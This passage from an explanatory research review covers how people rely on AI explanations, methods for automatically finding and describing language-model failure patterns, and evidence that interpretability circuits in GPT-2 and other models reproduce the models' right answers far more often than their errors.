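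Participants' ratings were a poor guide to how useful the explanations were. They rated 83.0% of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written those arguments afterwards. They found the full reasoning from the model that gave the answer helpful in only 56.5% of cases. When they found this reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and correctly judged whether the answer was right 55.8% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged correctly 66.7% of the time. Answers were wrong more often when participants found the reasoning unhelpful, so that rating was a useful warning.

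### Checking an explanation against the evidence

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested two other remedies, cited sources and visible inconsistencies. According to Palod and colleagues, both reduced reliance on incorrect answers, while explanations again increased reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. The reason the sources helped is less clear. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) points out that Kim's participants opened a source only 22–28% of the time. The researchers had chosen trustworthy sources, so the sources' reputations may have influenced participants more than their content did. If so, a wrong answer with reputable links might still persuade people.

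Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to each assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. For every claim, a language model gave a verdict of true or false and a percentage for its certainty. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain, and a third got no explanation. Everyone could open the two documents on which the verdict was based, which appeared in the same window as the model's output, without the names of their sources.

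The researchers first planned to ask whether each claim was true. In trial sessions, people answered by reading the documents and largely ignored the AI, so the final experiment asked participants to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. It measured whether people relied on the right verdicts, not how accurately they judged the claims.

People followed correct verdicts 73% of the time and incorrect ones 36% of the time. The type of explanation made no significant difference. People who read explanations of the verdict followed incorrect verdicts 39% of the time, compared with 32% for those who read explanations of uncertainty and 36% for those who read neither. The three groups followed a correct verdict or declined an incorrect one in 68%, 70% and 69% of cases, respectively. Readers still rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the verdict alone.

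The explanations changed how people worked. Without explanations, 83% of people opened both documents for every claim, compared with 57% of those who read explanations of the verdict and 55% of those who read explanations of uncertainty. Some readers apparently used the explanation as a summary so they didn't have to read everything. Others compared it with the documents and caught mistakes. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

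In one example from the study materials, the claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The explanation of uncertainty quoted the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" as evidence for the claim. Anyone who opened the document would see that these words came from a headline denying that a professor had said this.

This kind of checking was easy because the documents were short and participants could open them with one click. Warren and colleagues warn that selective quotation would be harder to spot in longer or more complex documents. The experiment also can't show how much the evidence itself reduced overreliance, because every group had access to it. People can also misjudge evidence. Without source names to go by, some participants trusted documents more if they contained statistics.

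### Highlighted words and invented reasons

This kind of evidence is not always available. For example, someone reading a hotel review usually can't find out whether the writer stayed there. Researchers have therefore often used fake reviews to study explanations.

Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, trained a simple classifier on 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half of them written by people paid to invent them. The words "Chicago", "luxury" and "husband" were among the strongest signs of a fake. The researchers asked language models what writing habits might explain such words. One suggestion was that fake reviews often use prominent place and brand names, while genuine ones describe particular features of the room. The researchers tested the suggestions by giving them to four language models used to spot the fakes, and accuracy rose by two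 to five points.

Eight people then looked at reviews with the classifier's verdict, first with only the important words highlighted and then with the language patterns as well. All eight found the highlighted words confusing. They tried to work out why the classifier had picked them, and either gave up or invented reasons unrelated to how it worked. With the patterns, all eight began to reason about how the reviews were written. Seven accepted the patterns that fitted their own ideas about fake reviews and rejected others. These observations come from interviews and don't show whether people's judgements improved.

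Better evidence on accuracy comes from an earlier experiment with 220 crowdworkers, which Qu and colleagues summarise. People who had seen the language patterns were significantly better at spotting fake reviews without the classifier's help than people who had seen only the highlighted words. This does not show that they could also predict the classifier's mistakes. The researchers treat the patterns as hypotheses about the data, which may not match what the classifier does.

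*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) introduced a test of what people know about the classifier itself. Participants guess whether the classifier will call a hotel review genuine or fake, then edit the review to try to change its output. They can see which words influence the classifier while they practise but not during the test that follows, when they have to rely on what they have learned.

Explanations look much better when people rate them. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), 166 people compared highlighted words with explanations in ordinary language. On a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favour ordinary language, the average was 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for ease of understanding, 1.22 for trust and 1.20 for support in making a decision. Ratings of persuasiveness and mental effort also favoured ordinary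 language. The scales overlapped heavily, with a correlation of about 0.99 between satisfaction and ease of understanding, so these are probably not six separate findings, and participants may have been expressing one overall preference.

The study didn't test whether this preference led to better decisions, and the way the researchers produced the explanations gives some reason to doubt that it did. They interviewed ten people about what makes a review look fake, then told a language model to judge reviews by those signs and explain its judgments in those terms. Readers are likely to find such explanations convincing because they share the beliefs behind them, including the mistaken ones. One of the ten had believed that fake reviews are long and polished, and learned during the interview that they often aren't. A classifier may also have used quite different signs from those in the explanations.

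### Predicting where a translation fails

Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, gave 45 people a task that required predicting failures. Participants received passages of spoken French with a machine translation into English, and a separate program had to answer a question about each passage from the English text. They could replace any sentence with a professional translation. Each passage was worth up to 12 points, which fell in proportion to the number of sentences replaced, reaching zero if they replaced them all. They lost six points if they missed the error that made the program fail. To score well, they had to predict which sentences were translated badly enough to make the program answer incorrectly.

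One group of 15 saw likely errors highlighted in the translation, another saw a written transcript of the speech, and the third had no extra help. The program answered 70.0% of questions correctly with highlighting, 68.0% with transcripts and 64.6% without help. But highlighting had the lowest average total score, at 38.5 points, compared with 49.8 with transcripts and 46.9 without help. People tended to replace whatever was highlighted, including sentences that would have done no harm. The highlighting software also had an advantage it would lack in real use, because it could compare the translation with a correct English text.

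People with intermediate French scored an average of 56.7 with transcripts and 30.0 without help. But fluent speakers scored lower with transcripts, averaging 54.2 compared with 71.0 without, perhaps because those who had a transcript listened less carefully. Each of these groups had only five or six people, so the averages could easily change with a larger sample.

Fluent and intermediate French speakers got better at predicting errors as they went along, but people with basic French did not. Participants learned most easily from translations that sounded unnatural or ended abruptly. They were worst at using the topic as a clue, although the system made more errors on sports than on science. A sports passage can read well and still contain a serious mistake, and nobody had told participants that sports passages were riskier. To warn them, the researchers first had to compare the system's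 errors across many passages.

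## Can failure patterns be found and described automatically?

Software can compare a model's errors across many inputs, as the researchers did with the French translations, and a language model can then describe the patterns.

### Two ways to find a pattern

One way is to look for inputs that resemble each other and see where the errors pile up:

1. An embedding model turns each input into a vector, a long list of numbers. Inputs with similar meanings get similar vectors.
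2. A clustering algorithm groups the vectors that lie close together.
3. The software works out the error rate in each cluster and keeps the clusters where it is unusually high. These are the error groups.
4. A language model reads examples from each error group and describes what they share.

The other way is to ask directly what separates the wrong cases from the right ones:

1. The software draws a sample of inputs that the model got wrong and a sample of inputs that it got right.
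2. A language model reads both samples and suggests properties that are more common among the wrong cases.
3. A language model checks each suggestion against individual inputs, and the software keeps the suggestions that fit the wrong cases much more often than the right ones.

Clustering works badly when the cue behind the errors has little to do with the main topic. Reviews of Friday dinners would probably be split among clusters about pizza, sushi and slow service, and perhaps none of these would have an unusually high error rate. A language model that compares misclassified reviews with correctly classified ones could notice the word "Friday", but it can read only a limited number of reviews at once, and it may suggest a pattern that sounds plausible but is wrong.

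*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) is an early system of the first kind. One example in the paper is a model that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays. Such models have learned to rely on the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, so they often miss collapsed lungs in patients who don't have a drain yet. Domino places inputs and phrases in the same vector space and names each cluster of inputs with a nearby phrase. In 1,235 tests with known error groups, it found 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the exact name in 35% of the tests. The inputs were photographs, medical images and recordings of brain activity, not text.

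SEAL, an interactive tool that Rajani and colleagues published in the same year, uses ordinary language to describe groups of examples with many errors. D5, which Zhong and colleagues published in 2023, belongs to the second kind. It describes how two collections of text differ, so it can find failure patterns when one collection holds the cases the model got wrong and the other holds those it got right.

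### Coverage and error ratio

A true description may still be too narrow or too broad to be of any use. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two numbers for judging this:

coverage = wrong cases that match the pattern ÷ all wrong cases

error ratio = wrong cases that match the pattern ÷ right cases that match it

(Idahl and colleagues used "coverage" differently, for the share of all examples that contain a planted cue.)

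Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and a pattern matches 60 wrong answers and 40 right ones. Its coverage is 60 ÷ 200 = 30%, and its error ratio is 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5. A user who stops relying on the model for these 100 questions avoids 60 wrong answers and gives up 40 right ones. The error rate on the other 900 questions is 15.6%, compared with 20% on all 1,000.

A pattern has to be judged on both its coverage and its error ratio. A pattern that matches every question covers 100% of the errors, but its error ratio is 200 ÷ 800 = 0.25, the same as the model's overall ratio. A pattern that matches three wrong answers and one right one has an error ratio of 3, but it covers only 1.5% of the errors. Stringham and colleagues used a minimum error ratio of 0.5, meaning the model is wrong on at least one in three of the questions a pattern matches. They note that the right threshold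 depends on the stakes, and that in medicine a lower ratio may justify a warning.

### DISCERN

Descriptions of clusters are often too broad. In *DiScErN*, Menon and Srivastava (2024) tried to make them more precise by using counterexamples. They worked with text classifiers small enough to run on a phone, and used larger language models only to diagnose and improve those classifiers.

DISCERN begins with the clustering method described above. GPT-3.5 writes a first description of each error group. Then a second language model, Mixtral, judges whether the description fits each of a set of texts from inside and outside the cluster, and GPT-3.5 uses the results to rewrite the description. This continues until the description fits more than 80% of the texts inside the cluster and less than 20% of those outside, or five rounds have passed. For one cluster of news articles, the refined description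 mentioned that the articles were about debates, which the first description had not captured as precisely.

A description that passes this test identifies the cluster, but it may not explain what caused the errors, because the test doesn't compare the cases in the cluster that the model got wrong with those it got right.

The descriptions then guide the choice of new training data. In the main experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote labelled examples to fit each description, and the researchers retrained the classifier with them included. The table shows the percentage accuracy of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, before and after adding 1,000 examples.

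| Task | Before | New examples imitate the cluster, no description | First description | Refined description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 58.5 | 78.0 | 79.0 | 79.2 |
| Topic of news article | 75.8 | 80.7 | 81.0 | 83.4 |
| Sentiment of tweets about Covid | 47.7 | 48.1 | 48.6 | 49.1 |

Accuracy on question types rose by more than 20 points, but nearly all of that gain was achieved without any description. Adding the refined description raised accuracy by a further 1.2 points on question types, 2.8 on news and 1.0 on tweets. Results typically varied by one or two points between repeated runs, and only the 2.8-point difference on news was statistically significant. Every version in the table used the clusters, so the experiment doesn't show how much the classifiers would have gained from 1,000 extra examples produced without them.

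Refining the descriptions made less difference when a better model, GPT-4, wrote them. Accuracy on question types was 81.1% with the first description and 79.6% with the refined one. On news, it was 86.4% with the first and 86.9% with the refined one.

The median error rate in the error groups fell from 100% to 0% for question types and from 72.7% to 27.8% for tweets. These figures may overstate the improvement, because Menon and Srivastava measured accuracy on the same texts that they had clustered to find the errors, not on held-out data. They also report only net accuracy, so it is unknown how many correct predictions became wrong.

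The descriptions can also help developers decide which real texts to label. Mixtral searched a pool of unlabelled texts for those that fitted a description, and the researchers added these to the training set with their correct labels. For question types and tweets, this worked better than choosing texts at random. Choosing the texts about which the classifier was least confident mostly worked better still, especially when only a few texts could be labelled. This method is much simpler because it needs no clusters or descriptions, but it doesn't show the developer what is wrong.

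In a test with 24 participants, descriptions of error groups helped people recognise which texts belonged to a group better than examples did. Participants saw either a description of the group or examples from it, then judged new texts. Those with a description were right 79.2% of the time, and those with examples 62.5%. The test did not measure whether participants could predict if the classifier would be wrong on a particular text.

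### EvalTree

DISCERN's clusters depend on a setting that fixes how similar two texts must be to count as one group. If the groups are too large, a serious weakness can disappear in the average. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, avoid choosing a single size by building a tree of skills, from broad to narrow:

1. A language model reads each test question with its solution and names the skill that the question requires.
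2. An embedding model turns the names of the skills into vectors.
3. A clustering algorithm splits the questions into between two and ten groups, splits each group again, and continues down to single questions.
4. A language model describes each group by summarising the groups below it.

The tree contains all the questions, including those the model answered correctly, so the software can calculate the accuracy on every branch. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 75.1% of problems about combinations and arrangements and 49.1% of problems that apply trigonometry to geometric figures.

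EvalTree reports a branch only if the model's accuracy on it, and on each of the larger branches directly beneath it, is significantly below a threshold the user sets. If a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at basic arithmetic operations, EvalTree should therefore report abstract algebra and not algebra as a whole. Because EvalTree tests many branches without correcting for the number of tests, some will look weak by chance.

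To test whether the reports are accurate, Zeng and colleagues simulated a model with ten known weaknesses in mathematics. It had a 70% chance of answering an ordinary question correctly, and a 14% chance if the question required one weak skill. They compared EvalTree with TextDiff, a forerunner of D5, in which GPT-4o read 50 wrong and 50 right answers and suggested weaknesses. Each method reported ten weaknesses.

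| Measure | EvalTree | TextDiff |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: how far the reported weaknesses consist of questions that require a weak skill (%) | 71 | 48 |
| Recall: how much of the true weaknesses the report includes (%) | 81 | 95 |
| F1: a combined score, at most 1 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

TextDiff covered almost everything because its descriptions were vague. One of the ten planted weaknesses was the use of Vieta's formulas, which relate the solutions of a polynomial equation to its coefficients. EvalTree's description named these formulas, while TextDiff's described trouble with polynomials and their roots in general.

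Zeng and colleagues also tested whether such a report helps improve a real model. They had GPT-4o mini write 128 practice problems with solutions for the weaknesses that EvalTree had found in Llama 3.1 8B, then trained Llama further on them. On 1,000 held-out questions, accuracy rose 2.5 times as much as after training on 128 problems about mathematics in general. This is better evidence than DISCERN's, because the comparison isolates the value of the diagnosis, which did not use the test questions. But here too the improvement required retraining.

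A reported weakness may come from a flaw in the test. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a branch about communication in sensitive contexts. On this branch, 19.5% of requests were toxic, compared with 4.7% on the whole site, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. Training GPT-4 to win these votes would have made it worse by its developer's standard.

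### ErrorMap

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by what went wrong in the output, because knowing which topics a model is weak at doesn't tell a developer what errors it makes. For example, a model that is weak at trigonometry might be choosing the wrong formula, miscalculating or leaving half the question unanswered.

For each wrong answer, ErrorMap gives a language model the question, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. The language model lists what a correct solution requires, checks the wrong answer against each point, and writes a short label for the first major error. ErrorMap then groups the labels into categories, and can divide these into smaller ones. In one example, a Gemini model had to find all positive whole numbers whose cubes add up to 2,001. It found 10, 10 and 1 and noted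 that they could appear in three orders, but gave only one order as its final answer. ErrorMap labeled this error "Incomplete solution set".

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied this to 7,049 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets and found 17 categories, which they call ErrorAtlas. The most common failure was omitting something the task required (15.6% of failures), followed by misunderstanding the task (11.5%) and faulty logic (9.1%). Earlier research had paid little attention to omissions. They occurred in 31 of the 35 datasets, so a developer who looked only at the subjects of the questions could easily miss them.

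These percentages resemble coverage, but the categories have no error ratio because ErrorMap examines only wrong answers. Users also cannot apply the categories before the model answers. For example, "omits a required element" describes an answer, so it cannot be used to predict which questions will lead to omissions.

The labels are also somewhat unstable. A second language model accepted about 91% of the analyses. But when the researchers reworded the instructions and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand, 25 pairs named different errors and the other 75 differed only in detail or scope. One answer can contain several mistakes, and which comes first or counts as major is partly a matter of judgement. The paper does not test any repair based on the categories.

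### A failed attempt to teach people the patterns

Most people who use a language model cannot retrain it, but they could still use a known failure pattern to decide when not to rely on it. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents IntegrAI, a system built for this purpose. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers asked people to work out the patterns themselves, and only half described them accurately.

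IntegrAI requires data on how people behave as well as on where the model fails. The researchers recorded when people chose to rely on the AI in one study and what people answered without it in another. The software searches for regions of the vector space where a different choice about relying on the AI would have led to better answers. A language model describes each region and revises the description after seeing counterexamples, much as in DISCERN. People then learn the resulting rules in a training session.

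The training raised people's accuracy by 5.2% when they looked for traffic lights in noisy pictures with the help of an image model. It had no effect when they used GPT-3.5 to help answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection that covers dozens of school and professional subjects. Showing people the recommendations without any training made their answers worse.

Stringham and colleagues looked for the reason. GPT-3.5's errors might not follow any teachable pattern, the software might describe the patterns badly, or people might have learned something that the accuracy of their answers didn't measure.

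The researchers checked for patterns using labels people had already attached to the questions. MMLU sorts its questions by subject. MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, links each problem to one of 49 items in a curriculum, such as solving linear equations with one unknown. A label counted as a teachable pattern if its error ratio was at least 0.5.

By this standard, GPT-3.5 had five failure patterns on MathCAMPS, which together covered 37.6% of its errors, and GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. On the health questions in MMLU, two subjects met the standard and covered 36.7% of GPT-3.5's errors. All five mathematics subjects also met it, and together they covered 100% of the model's errors on the mathematics questions. The mathematics result is of limited use, because a user who learned all five patterns would know only to avoid GPT-3.5 for mathematics.

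### Recovering the known patterns

The researchers then hid the labels and tested whether four methods could rediscover these patterns. In the simplest, direct prompting, they gave GPT-4o all the wrong cases and asked what they had in common. D5 used right cases as well as wrong ones. IntegrAI and Mapper Graphs described clusters of vectors. Another language model, o3-mini, compared the descriptions with each known pattern and scored the best match from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Its scores for direct prompting agreed closely with those of a human judge.

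| Model and questions | Known patterns | Direct prompting | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | – |
| GPT-3.5, MathCAMPS | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MathCAMPS | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, MathCAMPS | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
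| GPT-3.5, MMLU mathematics | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU health | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Stringham and colleagues report that descriptions scoring 4 are usually detailed enough to teach, while those scoring 3 often leave out something important and may mislead. For the pattern "multiplying and dividing fractions", a description scored 4 if it mentioned multiplication or division with a mix of fractions and whole numbers. One that emphasised adding and subtracting fractions scored 2, and people taught it would have been wary of the wrong problems.

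Direct prompting did best overall, with scores of up to 4.47, but its average across the seven rows was only about 3.6. IntegrAI never scored above 3.25, even when it also received the model's written reasoning. Adding the reasoning helped in some cases and hurt in others, where the descriptions tended to mention how many steps a problem needed instead of its subject.

Direct prompting usually beat D5, which is surprising because wrong cases alone can't show what distinguishes them from right ones. The scoring may partly explain this, since it rewarded a method for finding the known patterns but didn't penalise it for describing others that were false. The known patterns were also topics, which are easy to recognise in a list of questions. D5's comparison with right cases might be more useful for a cue that appears across many topics, but this experiment didn't include one. The researchers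 also gave D5 and IntegrAI an unrealistic advantage by telling them how many patterns to find.

### What twenty people learned about GPT-3.5

A person may realise that GPT-3.5 will probably get a question wrong and still be unable to answer it, so the accuracy of their final answers stays the same even though they have learned something. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked 20 people to judge only whether they would use the AI for a question. The participants judged 20 MMLU questions, learned about the model's strengths and weaknesses from the descriptions IntegrAI had produced for the 2023 study, and then judged the same questions again.

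Of the 20 participants, 18 became better at anticipating failures. The average improvement was large compared with the differences between people and very unlikely to be due to chance. People without a graduate-level background in computer science gained 20 percentage points, and those with one gained 11. But some participants were right as little as 25% of the time after the lesson.

The effect varied widely between subjects. The table shows how often participants anticipated correctly whether the AI would fail, in percent.

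| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13 | 87 |
| Sociology | 33 | 67 |
| Elementary mathematics | 60 | 92 |
| High school computer science | 33 | 33 |
| Anatomy | 50 | 40 |
| High school statistics | 50 | 31 |
| Machine learning | 50 | 8 |
| Moral scenarios | 64 | 12 |

The lesson made people's predictions worse where they applied a description too widely. They had learned that the model does well on questions related to sociology, and many seem to have assumed that this included moral scenarios. They predicted failure on moral scenarios 16 times before the lesson and 3 times after it. People also became too distrustful of the model on statistics and machine learning, probably because of a warning about quantitative calculations. The descriptions did not mention any of the four subjects on which people got worse.

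The study had no control group that answered the questions twice without a lesson in between, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the same questions again. The scoring probably exaggerated the gain too. Participants were supposed to recognise when a question matched none of the descriptions. They did so 0% of the time before the lesson, when they hadn't seen any descriptions, and 63% of the time afterwards. The sample was also unusual. The researchers recruited doctoral students in language processing and their friends, because they trusted only two of the six crowdworkers in a pilot to have understood the task.

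Despite these problems, the study makes it unlikely that poor descriptions were the only reason people's answers didn't improve in the 2023 study by Mozannar and colleagues. IntegrAI was among the weaker methods at recovering known patterns, but people still learned something from its descriptions. Together, the two studies suggest that a warning helps most when the user has another way to get the answer.

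### The work left for people

All of these methods require knowing which answers are wrong. In the experiments, this information came with the datasets. A company that wants to find patterns in its own customers' questions has to pay people to mark the answers, and finding rare patterns requires marking many of them. If a type of question makes up 2% of the total, someone has to check about 1,000 answers to see 20 examples of it. EvalTree also uses a correct solution for each question. Where a dataset had none, Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o mini's answers, some of which may have been wrong.

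Someone also has to check the descriptions. In most of these studies, one language model judged what another had written, and both may miss the same errors. A stronger check is to write new inputs that fit the description and see whether the model being studied fails on them, as Jiang and colleagues did with Tulu-3's odd phrase. AI agents can now do part of this testing, but people still have to decide what error ratio justifies a warning, and word it so that readers don't apply a warning about sociology to moral scenarios.

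The results also go out of date. GPT-3.5 was already an old model when Stringham and colleagues published their study in December 2025, and none of the models they examined is current now. At least four of the five patterns they found for GPT-3.5 on school mathematics no longer met their threshold with GPT-4o. A user who had learned the old list would have avoided the newer model on problems it usually got right.

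## Do explanations of a model's internals account for its errors?

A failure pattern such as "trigonometry problems" shows where a model tends to go wrong, but not what happens inside the model when it does. To find out, researchers look for the components that produce an answer. They have mostly studied tasks that the model does well, and an accurate explanation of how a model succeeds can leave out most of what makes it fail.

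### How researchers propose and test a circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studies how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads in twelve layers, completes sentences that name two people. In one example, Mary and John go to the store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The next word should be the recipient, Mary. A simple rule gives the right answer: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

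The researchers worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced what one head sent to the output with what the same head produces for a sentence with three different names. If the model's preference for "Mary" dropped sharply, the head mattered. They then looked for the heads that influenced this one, and so on. They ended up with 26 heads, and the three main groups roughly follow the rule:

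- Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
- Inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from "John".
- Name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

The test of a circuit has three steps:

1. Keep the heads in the circuit running.
2. Replace the output of every other head with its average over sentences of the same form that contain three different names. The average preserves the grammar but removes any information about which name occurred twice.
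3. Check whether the model still prefers the right name.

Wang and colleagues measured this preference as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", averaged over many sentences. The average was 3.56 for the whole model, and the circuit's average was within 0.46 (13%) of that. They call this closeness faithfulness, but comparing averages doesn't show whether the circuit and the model give the same answer for each sentence.

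They also found that the model has backup heads, which took over when they disabled all the name movers, so the preference for the right name fell by only 5%. A good circuit should include these backups. To test for this, they disabled the same heads in the circuit and in the whole model and compared the two again. The results were close when they picked heads at random, but when they searched for the worst combinations, they found differences of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original score.

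The circuit did help the researchers predict a failure. Because the circuit relies on spotting the repeated name, they wrote passages in which both names occur twice. In one, the sentence "Mary had a good day" comes after John and Mary go to the store and before John gives away a bottle of milk. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of these passages, compared with 0.7% of ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit. They also don't explain why the model gets 0.7% of ordinary sentences wrong, where only one name is repeated.

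### Circuits that are right when the model is wrong

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits account for such errors. They split the prompts by whether the model had answered correctly and calculated two figures:

agreement on right answers = prompts on which the circuit gives the same right answer ÷ prompts the model gets right

agreement on errors = prompts on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer ÷ prompts the model gets wrong

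A circuit that answers "Mary" where the model answered "John" counts as a mismatch, even though "Mary" is correct.

For the recipient task, they generated 100,000 prompts and let GPT-2 small choose between the two names. It chose the wrong one 884 times. (The error rate depends on the set-up. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model on this task.)

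The tests covered the 26-head circuit and three circuits found by software. ACDC removes connections one at a time as long as the output barely changes. EAP-IG estimates the importance of each connection from how sensitive the output is to it. Edge Pruning learns which connections to switch off. All three methods are designed to find circuits that reproduce the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

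When the activity outside each circuit was replaced with average activity, the four circuits matched 97.3–99.5% of the model's right answers but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. The table also gives results for replacing it with activity from a single sentence with three different names.

| Circuit | Size | Errors matched, average activity (%) | Errors matched, single sentence (%) | Right answers matched, single sentence (%) |
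|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 15.2 | 40.6 | 91.2 |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 11.8 | 24.8 | 91.5 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 41.7 | 51.4 | 97.8 |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 11.4 | 17.6 | 93.7 |

There are only two possible answers, so a circuit that matches 15.2% of the model's errors gives the right name in the other 84.8%. It does the task better than the model it is supposed to explain. The cause of those errors must therefore lie mostly outside the circuit.

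A single overall score hides this because errors are so rare. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of prompts, and a circuit matches 98% of its right answers and 15% of its errors:

overall agreement = 0.99 × 98% + 0.01 × 15% = 97.2%

A circuit that always gave the right answer would do even better, with 99%, though it would not reproduce a single error.

The software may also miss errors partly because they are rare and it has few to learn from, but that can't be the whole explanation. On a set of difficult school science questions, errors made up 38.4% of the examples used to find a circuit in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections still matched 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

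Giving errors more weight during the search produced a circuit that reproduced more of the model's errors but fewer of its right answers. When the researchers made errors count for half of the total in ACDC, agreement on errors in the recipient task rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On 1,000 prompts where the model makes ten errors, the new circuit would reproduce about three more errors and about 76 fewer right answers.

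### When the decision was close

When a model makes an error, it often scores the wrong answer only slightly above the right one. Isolating a circuit by removing most of the network changes the scores a little, which may be enough to reverse such a close decision. The circuit could therefore fail to reproduce many of the model's errors even if it contains every component that specifically causes them.

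Zhang and colleagues checked this by pairing each error with a right answer that the model had chosen by a similar margin. In some settings the gap disappeared. A circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 80.0% of the model's right answers to the difficult science questions, but only 46.7% of the right answers paired with errors. It reproduced 54.9% of the errors, so it did no worse on errors than on similarly close right answers.

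In the recipient task, the gap remained for every circuit and substitute tested. With average activity substituted, the 26-head circuit matched 94.9% of the close right answers and 14.8% of the errors. For the EAP-IG circuit, the gap shrank from 57.4 to 39.5 points.

The results also varied when a small model filled in a computer program's documentation. With average activity, the EAP-IG circuit matched 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the right answers. For the circuit found by hand, switching to activity from a single example narrowed the gap from 41.3 points to 8.2, but mostly because the share of right answers it matched fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. A small gap is therefore a good result only if the circuit matches a high share of both errors and right answers.

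### Repairing the explanation

If components outside the circuit cause the errors, adding those components should bring the errors back. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the 26-head circuit. They searched 3,574 pairs of an attention head and a sentence position, and chose 63 that made the circuit reproduce more errors without losing many right answers.

They then tested the larger circuit on 26,000 held-out prompts, of which GPT-2 small got 225 wrong. Agreement on errors rose from 32 (14.2%) to 169 (75.1%). Agreement on right answers fell by 106 prompts, or 0.41 percentage points, from 99.34% to 98.93%. On another 5,200 new prompts, it fell by 0.85 points.

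This repaired only the explanation, so GPT-2 small still makes all 225 mistakes. The circuit now makes most of them too, which lets researchers trace how they arise.

Any larger circuit might resemble the model more closely, so the researchers also added random heads in the same arrangement. These circuits reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors. Another simple way to reproduce errors is to make the original circuit slightly favour the repeated name on every prompt. When this bias was adjusted to lose the same number of right answers, the circuit reproduced only 20.4% of the errors. The 63 additions therefore seem to carry information about which sentences go wrong.

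Some of this information comes from the object being given. For example, the model completed "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney" instead of "Sara". The researchers took the 137 errors that the larger circuit had newly reproduced and replaced what the added heads had read from the object with what they would have read from "snack". The circuit then gave the right name for 107 of the 137. When they repeated this with the output of the inhibition heads held fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. The object apparently interferes with the heads that should keep the model from choosing the repeated name. The researchers don't know which property of the object is responsible.

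The larger circuit still misses 56 of the 225 errors, and this detailed analysis covers one circuit in one old model. Reproducing an error also doesn't prove that the circuit computes it the way the model does, because, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out, a circuit can match the model on one input while computing something very different. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), 17 of 59 circuits from EAP, the method EAP-IG builds on, scored below 0.3 even on the data they came from, on a scale where the full model scores 1 and a model with everything disabled scores 0.

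### Labels written by language models

After finding the relevant components, someone must also explain what each one does. A sparse autoencoder can produce hundreds of thousands of features, far more than people can examine. Researchers therefore show a language model some texts in which a feature is active and ask it to label the feature, for example as "city names".

A second language model usually scores the label. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes three common tests:

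- In simulation, the scoring model reads the label and predicts how active the feature will be at each word. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity.
- In detection, it decides which of several texts activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, it decides which words within a text activate the feature.

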